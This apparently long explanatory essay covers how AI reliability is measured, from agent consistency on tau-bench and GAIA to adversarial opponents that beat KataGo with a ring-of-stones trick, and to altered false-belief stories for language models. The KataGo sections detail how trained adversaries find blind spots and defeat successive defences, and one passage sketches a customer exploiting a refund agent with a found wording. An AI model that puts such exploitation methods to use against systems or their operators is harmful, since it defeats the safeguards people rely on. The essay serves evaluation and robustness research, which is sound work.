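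Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA is more sensitive to wording because it has few constraints. In τ-bench, a slightly misread request still leads to one of a small number of valid actions. In GAIA, an agent that misreads a question may search for the wrong thing and then base every later step on what it finds. A misreading has less chance to compound in an exam question, which may be why paraphrasing did not lower Claude Opus 4.5's score in *Brittlebench*.

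### The same task five times

An agent can also give different results when nothing has changed. For example, it might approve three of five identical refund requests and deny the other two. Rabanser and colleagues call the opposite property *outcome consistency* and compute it for each task as

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. They then average the results over all tasks. A task that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. Four readers pointed this out independently, and the team corrected it.

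Consistency and robustness are different properties. Two agents can both have 60% accuracy when one always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and the other has a 60% chance of solving each task. If both score 60% again on reworded tasks, both have a robustness ratio of 1, but the first agent's outcome consistency is 1 and the second's is about 0.04.

A tester first has to measure how consistently an agent performs on the original task, because an agent that fails a reworded task might have failed it anyway. The tester can run the original five times and each of five paraphrases once, then compare how much the results vary in each group. Only extra variation among the paraphrases is evidence that wording affects the results.

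GPT-5.5's results on τ-bench varied between runs even without a perturbation. The researchers describe five runs per task, but the model's published figures fit three. Three runs of 26 tasks make 78 attempts, and 62 successes would give the published 79.5%. Five runs make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes rounds to that percentage. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 for outcome consistency, so 21 unanimous tasks and five mixed ones would produce GPT-5.5's score of 0.829. Since results on five tasks varied without a perturbation, the model's loss of fewer than two tasks when formats changed may well be chance.

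GPT-5.5 was less consistent on GAIA. Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model gives an accuracy of 62.8%, and the agent with that accuracy in the GAIA table has an outcome consistency of 0.60. When agents reached a correct result, they tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, as when a programmer sometimes writes the tests before the code and sometimes after. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

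### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

The study's main conclusion is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only a little. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability means how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Consistency combines the agent's outcomes, sequence of actions and use of resources.

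Some of this lag comes from how the scores work. The least accurate agent on the dashboard solved 16.7% of tasks, but its reliability score was 0.69. It failed most tasks every time, which counts as consistent, and it had little accuracy to lose. The most reliable agent solved 74.6% of tasks and scored 0.87. Its outcome consistency was 0.83, close to the least accurate agent's 0.80, even though it mostly repeated successes rather than failures.

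Reliability therefore had less room to rise, so a fairer comparison is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the better agent closed. It closed 70% of the gap in accuracy, going from 16.7% to 74.6%, and 58% of the gap in reliability, going from 0.69 to 0.87. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw scores.

Outcome consistency is easier to interpret if evaluators separately count the tasks that an agent always solves, always fails and sometimes solves. A company that uses an agent for refunds would want all three numbers. It can have a person handle the tasks that the agent always fails, but it can't predict when the agent will fail a task that it sometimes solves.

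### Whether capable agents need a separate test

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, against the objection that sufficiently capable agents will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, but current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Below that level, one agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its developers can identify, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time.

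The consistency formula shows how quickly the objection becomes stronger. At a given accuracy *a*, average outcome consistency can range from (2*a* − 1)², when every task has the same chance of success, to 1 or very close to it.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

At 80% accuracy, about the level of the best agents in the study, consistency can range from 0.36 to 1, so measuring it adds a lot of information. At 99% accuracy, measuring consistency adds much less, although a 1% failure rate may still be too high for a system that moves money.

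The objection is weaker for robustness. An agent could solve every original task and still fail every paraphrase, so perfect baseline accuracy doesn't guarantee any success on changed tasks. Someone could define capability as success on all versions of a task, but measuring capability would then require the same perturbations as measuring robustness.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much damage a failure causes. A misnamed folder and a deleted database each count as one failed task. The researchers therefore score harm separately, using a language model to look for violations such as incorrect refunds and skipped identity checks. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. A tester could apply the same scoring to the runs with tool faults to see whether agents that fail stop safely or take harmful actions.

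### Raising the fault rate

If an agent scores close to 1 at a low fault rate, the next step is to make faults more common. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) varies the level of tool failure and the strength of the changes to a task, and it repeats each task to measure how often an agent succeeds on every attempt. The idea of causing failures on purpose comes from chaos engineering, in which software engineers break parts of a service to see whether the rest keeps working.

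A simple calculation shows why testing at several fault levels is better than testing at one. Suppose a task takes ten tool calls, every fault is visible and independent of the others, and the agent would succeed if there were no faults. The table gives the agent's chance of success at different fault levels.

| Chance of a fault on each call | Gives up at the first fault | Retries a failed call once | Retries up to twice |
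|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 11% | 66% | 92% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 17% | 52% |

At a fault rate of 2%, roughly what the Princeton outline implies, a tester would need thousands of runs to distinguish an agent that retries once from one that retries twice. At 20%, their success rates differ by 26 percentage points. The curves also show that the agent that retries twice loses little performance until faults become very common, while the one that never retries has lost most of its performance by a 10% fault rate.

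## Go programs that beat champions and lose to odd play

The tool faults in those tests occurred at random, but an opponent in a game can look for the situations that a program handles worst and steer every game towards them. In Go, a program far stronger than any human player lost nearly every game to such an opponent, even though a beginner could beat that opponent.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures the group by filling the last of them. Changing the opponent leaves the rules, board and scoring the same, so this perturbation is hard to object to. If the new opponent plays badly, the task should become easier.

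### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo at 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

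Researchers trained a second program against frozen copies of KataGo. The second program learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or to one with more search.

The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by a trick. KataGo passed too early, which ended the game while it was behind under the computer scoring rules. Human players would have agreed to remove some of the stones that cost KataGo the game, so this result is open to the objection that the scoring was at fault. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained another opponent, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. It found a different weakness, which also worked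 against KataGo without the bar on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The opponent's true win rate in the last row is probably between 57% and 84%, so it still wins more than half the games. At that setting, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

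The same opponent lost to a Go novice on the team. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server and reached only a beginner's rank. It falls far behind early and depends on one large capture later, which people anticipate. Amateurs therefore beat the opponent, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs.

A Go expert on the team learned the opponent's strategy by studying its games, then used it without help from a computer. The expert won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on the server, and won again after giving it nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The expert could exploit the weakness without the access to KataGo's network and the great deal of computation that were needed to find it.

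### A ring of stones

The attack starts with a small group of the opponent's stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties until the opponent can capture the whole ring at once.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the opponent set up the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

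The misjudgement depends on the ring. The researchers broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone, which left the best move the same and changed the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is a sharp failure, since changing one unimportant stone reverses the program's judgement.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network may pass information about liberties from stone to stone around the ring without detecting when that information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and a later experiment with another kind of network makes it less likely to be complete.

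### One game in a million

Suppose a program wins every game except those that enter one region of play, and ordinary games enter it once in a million. A tester who samples 10,000 ordinary games has a 99% chance of never seeing it, and would need about three million games to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who never sees it will report a win rate of 100%, which is very close to the true rate of 99.9999%.

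Now an opponent learns to steer 97% of its games into the region, and the program's win rate drops to 3%, even though the program hasn't changed. The "one in a million" figure described how the earlier opponents played, not a fixed property of the program.

Wang and colleagues say that rings are very uncommon in normal games, but don't say how often they occur. Players had used KataGo as a partner and to analyse their games since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none had exploited this weakness.

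Sampling odd styles of play would not have revealed KataGo's weakness either. The researchers wrote several strange strategies by hand, such as playing random moves near the edge or mirroring the other player's moves. The edge strategy won 45% of its games when KataGo played black without search, but none of the strategies worked well once KataGo used at least four visits per move. A tester who drew opponents from this collection would have concluded that KataGo copes with odd play, which is true for nearly all odd play. KataGo fails the robustness axiom only if the admissible family includes the trained opponent.

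### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Each worked against the original opponent, but newly trained opponents defeated all three.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small fraction of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original opponent had lost all 400 test games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

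The second defence repeated this contest for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest opponent, which then trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final version lost only a few percent of its games against the opponents from its training. It had also become somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, and the undefended KataGo beat it in 66% of games.

For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, while a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. If neighbour-to-neighbour processing had caused the vulnerability, this change should have helped.

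The table shows how often new opponents won. The last column gives the computation used for each opponent, including the earlier opponent its training started from, as a share of the computation used for the program.

| Program | New opponent | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
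| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round opponent | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained, first | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained, second | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

Training the vision transformer's opponent took more compute than training the vision transformer itself, because the transformer had relatively little training. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then can't take a stone back, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The other attacks in the table all use rings of stones, which vary in size and shape.

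KataGo's developer added positions from the first two attacks to its training between the two versions in the table. The old ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's fell from 91% to zero at 512. The new ring attack then won 75% of its games against the updated version. Over the nine rounds, defending against known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training opponents to find new ones took 5,114.

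Outside games, too, a network retrained against one attack can remain vulnerable to others. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining cut the success rate of one attack from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker found another weak point.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness in Go, because a program that plays only itself may never have to learn about rings. Ju, Wu and colleagues cast some doubt on this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. On 24 recorded games by the original opponent, the measured probability of a successful attack was 70% for a convolutional network and 24% for one that alternates convolutional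 and transformer layers. The convolutional network was vulnerable even though it had learned from human games, so the rarity of rings in any normal collection of games may be enough to cause the problem.

The mixed network's result is encouraging, but the 24 games tested it only against an old attack. Earlier defences also resisted old attacks, and failed only when someone trained a new opponent against them. We can't tell from these games whether the mixed network would hold up against a newly trained opponent.

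### What an unsuccessful search is worth

After the nine rounds, the ninth-round opponent won 59% of its games against the program at 4,096 visits, while the two separately trained opponents won only 4% and 5%. A tester who had trained just those two might have concluded that the program was safe once it searched enough.

When a search finds no failure, it may have stopped too soon or started in the wrong place, and it is hard to tell which. The original opponent, for example, made little progress for a few hundred processor-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo even when KataGo used a lot of search.

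Searching for weaknesses in several ways helps, because each trained opponent tends to exploit only one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less compute because it trains no opponent and instead searches for situations where a program fails. It can also test programs of any design.

### When a claim should cover searched-for failures

Average performance is the right measure for someone who uses KataGo to review their own games, because rings hardly ever occur in those games and nobody is trying to produce one. The worst case matters when somebody gains from a failure and can try repeatedly. For example, an airline's AI refund agent might approve an improper refund for one wording in a million. Random tests would miss it, but a customer who found the wording could use it every day and post it online.

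The worst case can also matter without an adversary, if a single failure would be disastrous or if a rare situation might become common. But a claim to withstand every possible opponent would be too strong, since a better Go program could beat KataGo just by playing better.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that excludes such defeats. They call a program *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could never consistently get a substantially better result by taking over some of its decisions. The person must act on purpose and without hindsight, but someone who knows the whole game chooses when they take over. KataGo fails this standard because an amateur could defend against the attacks practically every time.

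A claim of robustness can also state how much computation it allows for training an opponent. Tseng and colleagues define a relevant measure as the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. A developer might claim that no opponent trained with less than 10% of KataGo's computation wins more than half of its games at 4,096 visits. The results for May 2024 refute that claim, because an opponent trained with 9% of KataGo's computation won three quarters of its games. Experiments can only lower the estimate of the computation required, so such a claim remains provisional even if many attempts to refute it fail.

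### Losing once and losing every time

One reply is that human experts have exploitable habits too, which is true. But nobody can run the same test on a person, because no professional could play a learning program for thousands of processor-days without changing how they play. So we don't know what such a search would find.

People adapt after they lose. If a professional falls for a trick three times and then sees through it, the trick wins three games out of 100. Against a program that doesn't change between games, a trick that works 97% of the time wins about 97. Wang and colleagues assumed a fixed program because developers commonly release programs that way, and their results depend on that assumption.

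KataGo improved after its defeats only because its developer spent hours choosing positions by hand and then trained it for months. The improvement carried over poorly from one ring to another. Each new version lost to a ring of a slightly different shape, although Tseng and colleagues judge that a person who knows how to beat one of the ring attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. They suggest that updating the program while it plays might close this gap.

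Testers can measure this kind of repair by repeating a successful attack against the deployed system, including any updates from its developer, and counting how many times the system fails before the attack stops working. They can then try variants that a person would recognize as the same trick. KataGo's May 2024 version would do well on the first test, since the old ring attack won only 3% of games against it, but badly on the second.

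## Altered false-belief stories and what a failure shows

We can count KataGo's losses without deciding whether it understands Go. In many psychological tests, though, a score matters only as a sign of an ability that nobody can observe directly. When a small change to such a test makes a model's score collapse, some researchers conclude that the model never had the ability. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly concluded from altered maths problems that language models probably cannot reason logically. A drop in performance alone doesn't establish that a model lacks an ability, and the dispute over false-belief stories is a good case for working out what other evidence is needed.

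### Sam and the bag of popcorn

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others know, want or believe. Psychologists test it in children with *false-belief tasks*, in which a character believes something the child knows is wrong. In one kind, a container's label doesn't match its contents. In the other, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it.

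Kosinski (2023) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* that recent language models could pass both kinds of false-belief story, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. In one story, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. The model must complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". A version of GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%, which is the right answer because Sam has only the label to go on.

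Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent plastic and added to the story that its contents are visible. As before, the bag is full of popcorn, its label reads "chocolate", and Sam, who has never seen the bag, reads the label. Sam can now see the popcorn, but the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The model also failed when Sam couldn't read, when a friend she believed had told her that the bag held popcorn, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. It gave the wrong answer a probability of 87% to 98% in these three versions.

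A second question about the transparent bag gave a different result. After a sentence about Sam's delight at finding the bag, the model correctly completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn", at a probability of 58%. Ullman had first reported a failure here too, then traced it to an extra space between two sentences. The space had made "chocolate" the more likely answer, although it doesn't affect what Sam can see.

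Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is about 99%, yet it has probably memorized a table instead of learning to multiply.

### Controls and added hints

Kosinski replied that eight altered versions of two stories can't show how often a model fails, and that the model might simply not understand transparency. Kosinski also made the test stricter. Each of its 40 tasks now combined a false-belief story with three *true-belief controls*, in which the character has no reason to be mistaken. In one control, Sam opens the bag and looks inside before reading the label. Every story also had a reversed version, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label. Each story had two questions, so a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve a task.

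The GPT-3.5 version that Ullman had tested solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20% once the controls were counted. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. Part of each drop comes from the scoring, which counts a task as solved only if every answer is right. A model that answers each question correctly 95% of the time would solve 81% of tasks with four questions but only 44% of tasks with 16. Studies of children usually score less strictly, so the comparison with six-year-olds probably understates GPT-4's ability.

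None of the controls used a transparent container. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fourteen stories with transparent containers, 20 times each. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Both models were right about a fifth of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then added hints, each supplying an inference the models might have missed.

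| What the story states | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | – | 27% |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | – | 56% |

Stating that anyone can see inside made no difference, which counts against the idea that the models failed because they didn't know what "transparent" means. GPT-4 did well only when the story stated that Anna recognized the contents. That hint nearly gives the answer away, but it helps locate GPT-4's failure in the step from "she looks at it" to "she knows what it is". Pi and colleagues conclude that the models did more than match familiar patterns but had nothing as robust as human theory of mind.

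Kosinski tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4, like the one Pi and colleagues used, and it solved 90% of the tasks with labelled containers. Each task included a control in which the character looks inside the container before reading its false label. A model that always repeated the label would have failed this control, so GPT-4 wasn't just repeating labels either.

### People fail some of the altered stories too

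Ullman assumed that the alterations wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind, but hadn't tested them on people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) did so in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, after a reviewer criticized their first draft. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024), the reviewer objected that all their new false-belief stories followed the old pattern, and offered a different one. In it, Anna leaves Beth her purse, which has concert tickets in the side pocket. Beth thinks about taking the tickets out but doesn't. After Anna returns, Beth moves them to the front pocket. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket, which the reviewer counted as a mistake. But the story leaves out whether Anna saw Beth move the tickets, so a careful person might give the same answer.

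The researchers altered three stories about moved objects. In one, Lucy puts a carton of orange juice in the cupboard and goes to school, and Mia moves it to the fridge. They gave the standard and altered stories to 757 people, about 50 per version, and tested each model 15 times on each version.

People and models were nearly perfect on standard stories. When the containers were transparent, or when the juice stood *on* the cupboard and then *on* the fridge, people often wrongly answered that Lucy would look where she had left it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed these versions. People did better when Mia told Lucy beforehand that she would move the juice, but both GPT models failed that version too.

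This makes some of Ullman's alterations better evidence than others. The standard story includes a statement that Lucy doesn't know what happened while she was away. If the transparent version keeps that statement, a reader may take it as a hint that she still has her old belief, or may think the question is about where she will go first. A model that gives the same answer as many people do has not clearly shown that it lacks theory of mind. Failing the version in which Mia tells Lucy is stronger evidence against the model, because people mostly understood that version.

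Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, accept that people also did worse on altered stories, but point out that the models did significantly worse than people. Like Pi and colleagues, they cite this experiment when discussing containers with false labels, but it covered only moved objects, so it doesn't show how people would do with the transparent bag of popcorn.

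A fair human baseline requires people to read exactly the same text as the model, with only one story each so that they don't learn to expect the alteration. Asking them afterwards whether Lucy could see the juice also helps distinguish those who missed the glass doors from those who noticed them but still predicted that Lucy would look in the wrong place.

The tester can then compare the model's drop with people's. If people fall from 98% to 60% on an altered story and a model falls from 98% to 10%, whatever made the story harder for people could account for 38 points of the model's 88-point drop. The other 50 points need another explanation, which still may not be a missing theory of mind. Altered stories make other demands, such as physical reasoning or keeping track of more characters, and these may be harder for a model than for a person.

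### The argument from failure to missing ability

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out the reasoning behind conclusions like Ullman's in three steps:

1. If a model has an ability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of that type.
3. Our confidence that it has the ability should therefore fall, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

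Even a sound version of this argument should only lower confidence that the ability is present, without proving that it is absent. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that such failures can be informative but argue that the inference is harder to make than it looks.

One reason is the difference between *competence*, what a system is able to do, and *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in his work on language. Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machines in 2020, and Millière and Rathkopf applied it to language models in 2024. A tired person can get a sum wrong and still know how to add. Likewise, a model may have an ability but fail to use it because of something else the task requires.

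Counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" is a well-known example. Models receive text as tokens rather than letter by letter. The word may be split into "str", "aw" and "berry", so a wrong count may reflect this split rather than an inability to count. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception.

Someone could use this reply to excuse any failure by supposing a hidden obstacle. To make it testable, they have to name the obstacle and predict that performance will recover once it is removed. A tester could put spaces between the letters of "strawberry" and see whether the model then counts correctly. Pi and colleagues ran this kind of test on the transparent containers, and GPT-4's performance recovered only when the story stated that the character knew what was inside from looking.

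Researchers disagree about whether that step belongs to theory of mind. Kosinski compares the transparent bag to an intelligence-test question that poor children failed because they didn't know the word "regatta". On this view, the bag tests knowledge of materials. Pi and colleagues regard the inference from looking to recognizing as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. Before a failure can count against an ability, someone has to decide which features are essential to the ability and which merely accompany it in people. Grzankowski and colleagues call this general difficulty the *specificity problem*. Pi and colleagues' view is more convincing here, because working out what Anna knows from what she looks at is reasoning about Anna rather than about the bag's material.

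Grzankowski and colleagues also point to systematic human mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Nobody takes this mistake, known as the *Moses illusion*, to show that people cannot reason. Models make a similar mistake with an old riddle about a boy whose father dies in a car crash, and whose surgeon then says "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when the story was changed so that the mother died instead of the father.

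The comparison shows that one thoughtless answer doesn't rule out an ability to reason, but not all such failures are equal. Someone who falls for the Moses question can usually say who built the Ark when asked directly. A model's failure resembles the human one if the model also answers correctly when a tester draws attention to the change. The comparison is much weaker if the model keeps giving the old answer however clearly the tester points out the change.

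### How much a failure should change our confidence

Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model works out what Sam believes and that it merely repeats the label. The model then gives the label as its answer to an altered story. If *a* is the probability of this under the first explanation and *b* is its probability under the second, Bayes' rule says that the first now has probability

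*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The table uses invented values of *a* and *b*.

| What the tester observes | *a*: works out beliefs | *b*: repeats the label | Probability that it works out beliefs, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure on a story that competent readers often get wrong | 45% | 90% | 33% |
| One failure on a story that they rarely get wrong | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Failures on four different alterations, always giving the label | 5% | 66% | 7% |

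The first failure lowers the tester's confidence only from 50% to 33%, but the second lowers it much further, so the human baseline matters a great deal. Without that baseline, the tester has to guess *a*, and Ullman guessed too low for at least some of the stories about moved objects.

The four alterations in the table's last row change whether Sam can see the contents, whether she can read, what her friend tells her and whether she wrote the label. Each might be hard for its own reasons, but the label rule predicts the same wrong answer to all of them. The value of *b* is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If a competent reader had a 20% chance of failing each story independently, *a* would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The table uses 5% because the failures may share a cause, such as an ambiguous question, just as fifty variants of one maths template can fail together.

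The calculation also leaves out a third explanation, that the model can sometimes infer what people believe but misses some of the ways people learn things. This explanation fits GPT-4's results best, because it passed most of Kosinski's controls and answered correctly once a story stated that Anna recognized the contents. Its failures on the transparent-container stories are therefore good evidence that its ability was narrower than a person's, but they do little to show that it had no such ability.

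### Passing because of training on the alterations

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model has the ability because it now passes the altered stories. Hu and colleagues compare this to a robot in the mirror test, where an animal that touches a red mark on its own forehead seems to recognize its reflection. An engineer could get a robot to pass without recognizing its reflection by programming it to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot.

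Once altered stories are published, developers can easily train a model on them by accident. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4's training data probably included many established theory-of-mind tests. Ullman declined to supply a program for generating more alterations because developers could train a model on its output, and he apologized in a footnote for probably having caused the problem already. Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models that stay fixed, because a company can keep updating its own model after researchers report its failures.

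Two experiments with small models suggest how far such training carries over. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports gains of more than 40 to 60 points on benchmarks like those used in training. On OpenToM, which was kept out of training, the same models did no better than models without this training. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters scored 84.5% on a benchmark of nested beliefs, ahead of GPT-4o's 69.0%. It was trained on questions up to three levels deep, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks Cal thinks, but it could also handle questions four levels deep. The two results are compatible, since one more level of nesting is a smaller change than a new benchmark.

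*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that models have improved significantly on these tests since 2023. It attributes this mainly to more powerful models, and partly to a new robustness that may come from their training in reasoning. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes frontier models as brittle under simple changes to the format of such tests, and adds that a model that correctly predicts what someone believes does not always act accordingly. So the failures of 2023 are a poor guide to current models, but the improvement doesn't show whether these models work out beliefs more reliably or have learned the known alterations.

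A model's internal activity can provide evidence beyond its answers. The same survey describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models as they processed false-belief stories. The classifiers could separately recover what the character believed and what was true. This shows that the models represented the difference, though not that they used it in answering.

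Testers can also add a detail that reverses the effect of the familiar alteration. Suppose Sam's bag is transparent, but the false label wraps all the way round it and hides the popcorn. Sam should again believe that the bag holds chocolate. A model that has learned to ignore the label whenever a container is transparent will answer "popcorn", while one that works out what Sam can see will get both versions right.

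## Scores for breadth: the AGI score and ARC-AGI-3

The AGI score and ARC-AGI-3 are two of the best-known measures of general ability. The AGI score adds up a model's results on ten mental abilities, and ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into games it has never seen. Both can reveal gaps that a test with reworded questions would miss, but neither alters its tasks, so neither measures how much a small change to a task would lower performance.

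### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a model can't reach a high total by excelling at only a few. A score of 100% means AGI.

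| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
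| Long-term memory storage | Retaining a new story or a user's preferences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These models are old by late-2026 standards, so their scores are more useful for examining the measure than for judging current AI.

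A model that earns 5.7 points on each of the ten abilities would also total 57. The breadth axiom, G1, would distinguish that model from GPT-5 because G1 counts how many tasks reach a pass mark. If each ability counts as one task, GPT-5 reaches a pass mark of 0.8 on three abilities and GPT-4 on one. At a pass mark of 0.4, GPT-5 passes eight and GPT-4 passes four. The model with equal scores would pass all ten at 0.4 and none at 0.8.

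The total also leaves out how performance changes when the tasks do. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, which includes word problems, yet it did worse when Singh and colleagues gave maths problems new stories. Their selection of problems caused some of that loss, but the AGI score does not record any of it. Hendrycks and colleagues include distorted pictures among the images a model should recognize. But since the results go into one total, a model that recognizes every clean picture and no distorted ones could score the same as one that recognizes half of each.

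Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as more robust than a fixed dataset. The definition lists kinds of task rather than particular questions, and testers can assess a model by hand or use the best evaluations available. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the test. However, two testers may choose different questions and get different scores for the same model, and a fragile model can still score highly under a robust definition.

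### Penalizing an uneven profile

In an ordinary average, a strength can make up for a missing ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore uses a family of averages:

M(*p*) = ( (*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10 )^(1/*p*)

The ten scores, *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, are on a scale from 0 to 1. At *p* = 1, M(*p*) is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull M(*p*) down more. For two scores of 0.9 and 0.1, M(*p*) is 0.5 at *p* = 1, 0.3 as *p* approaches 0, and 0.18 at *p* = −1. The final measure averages M(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

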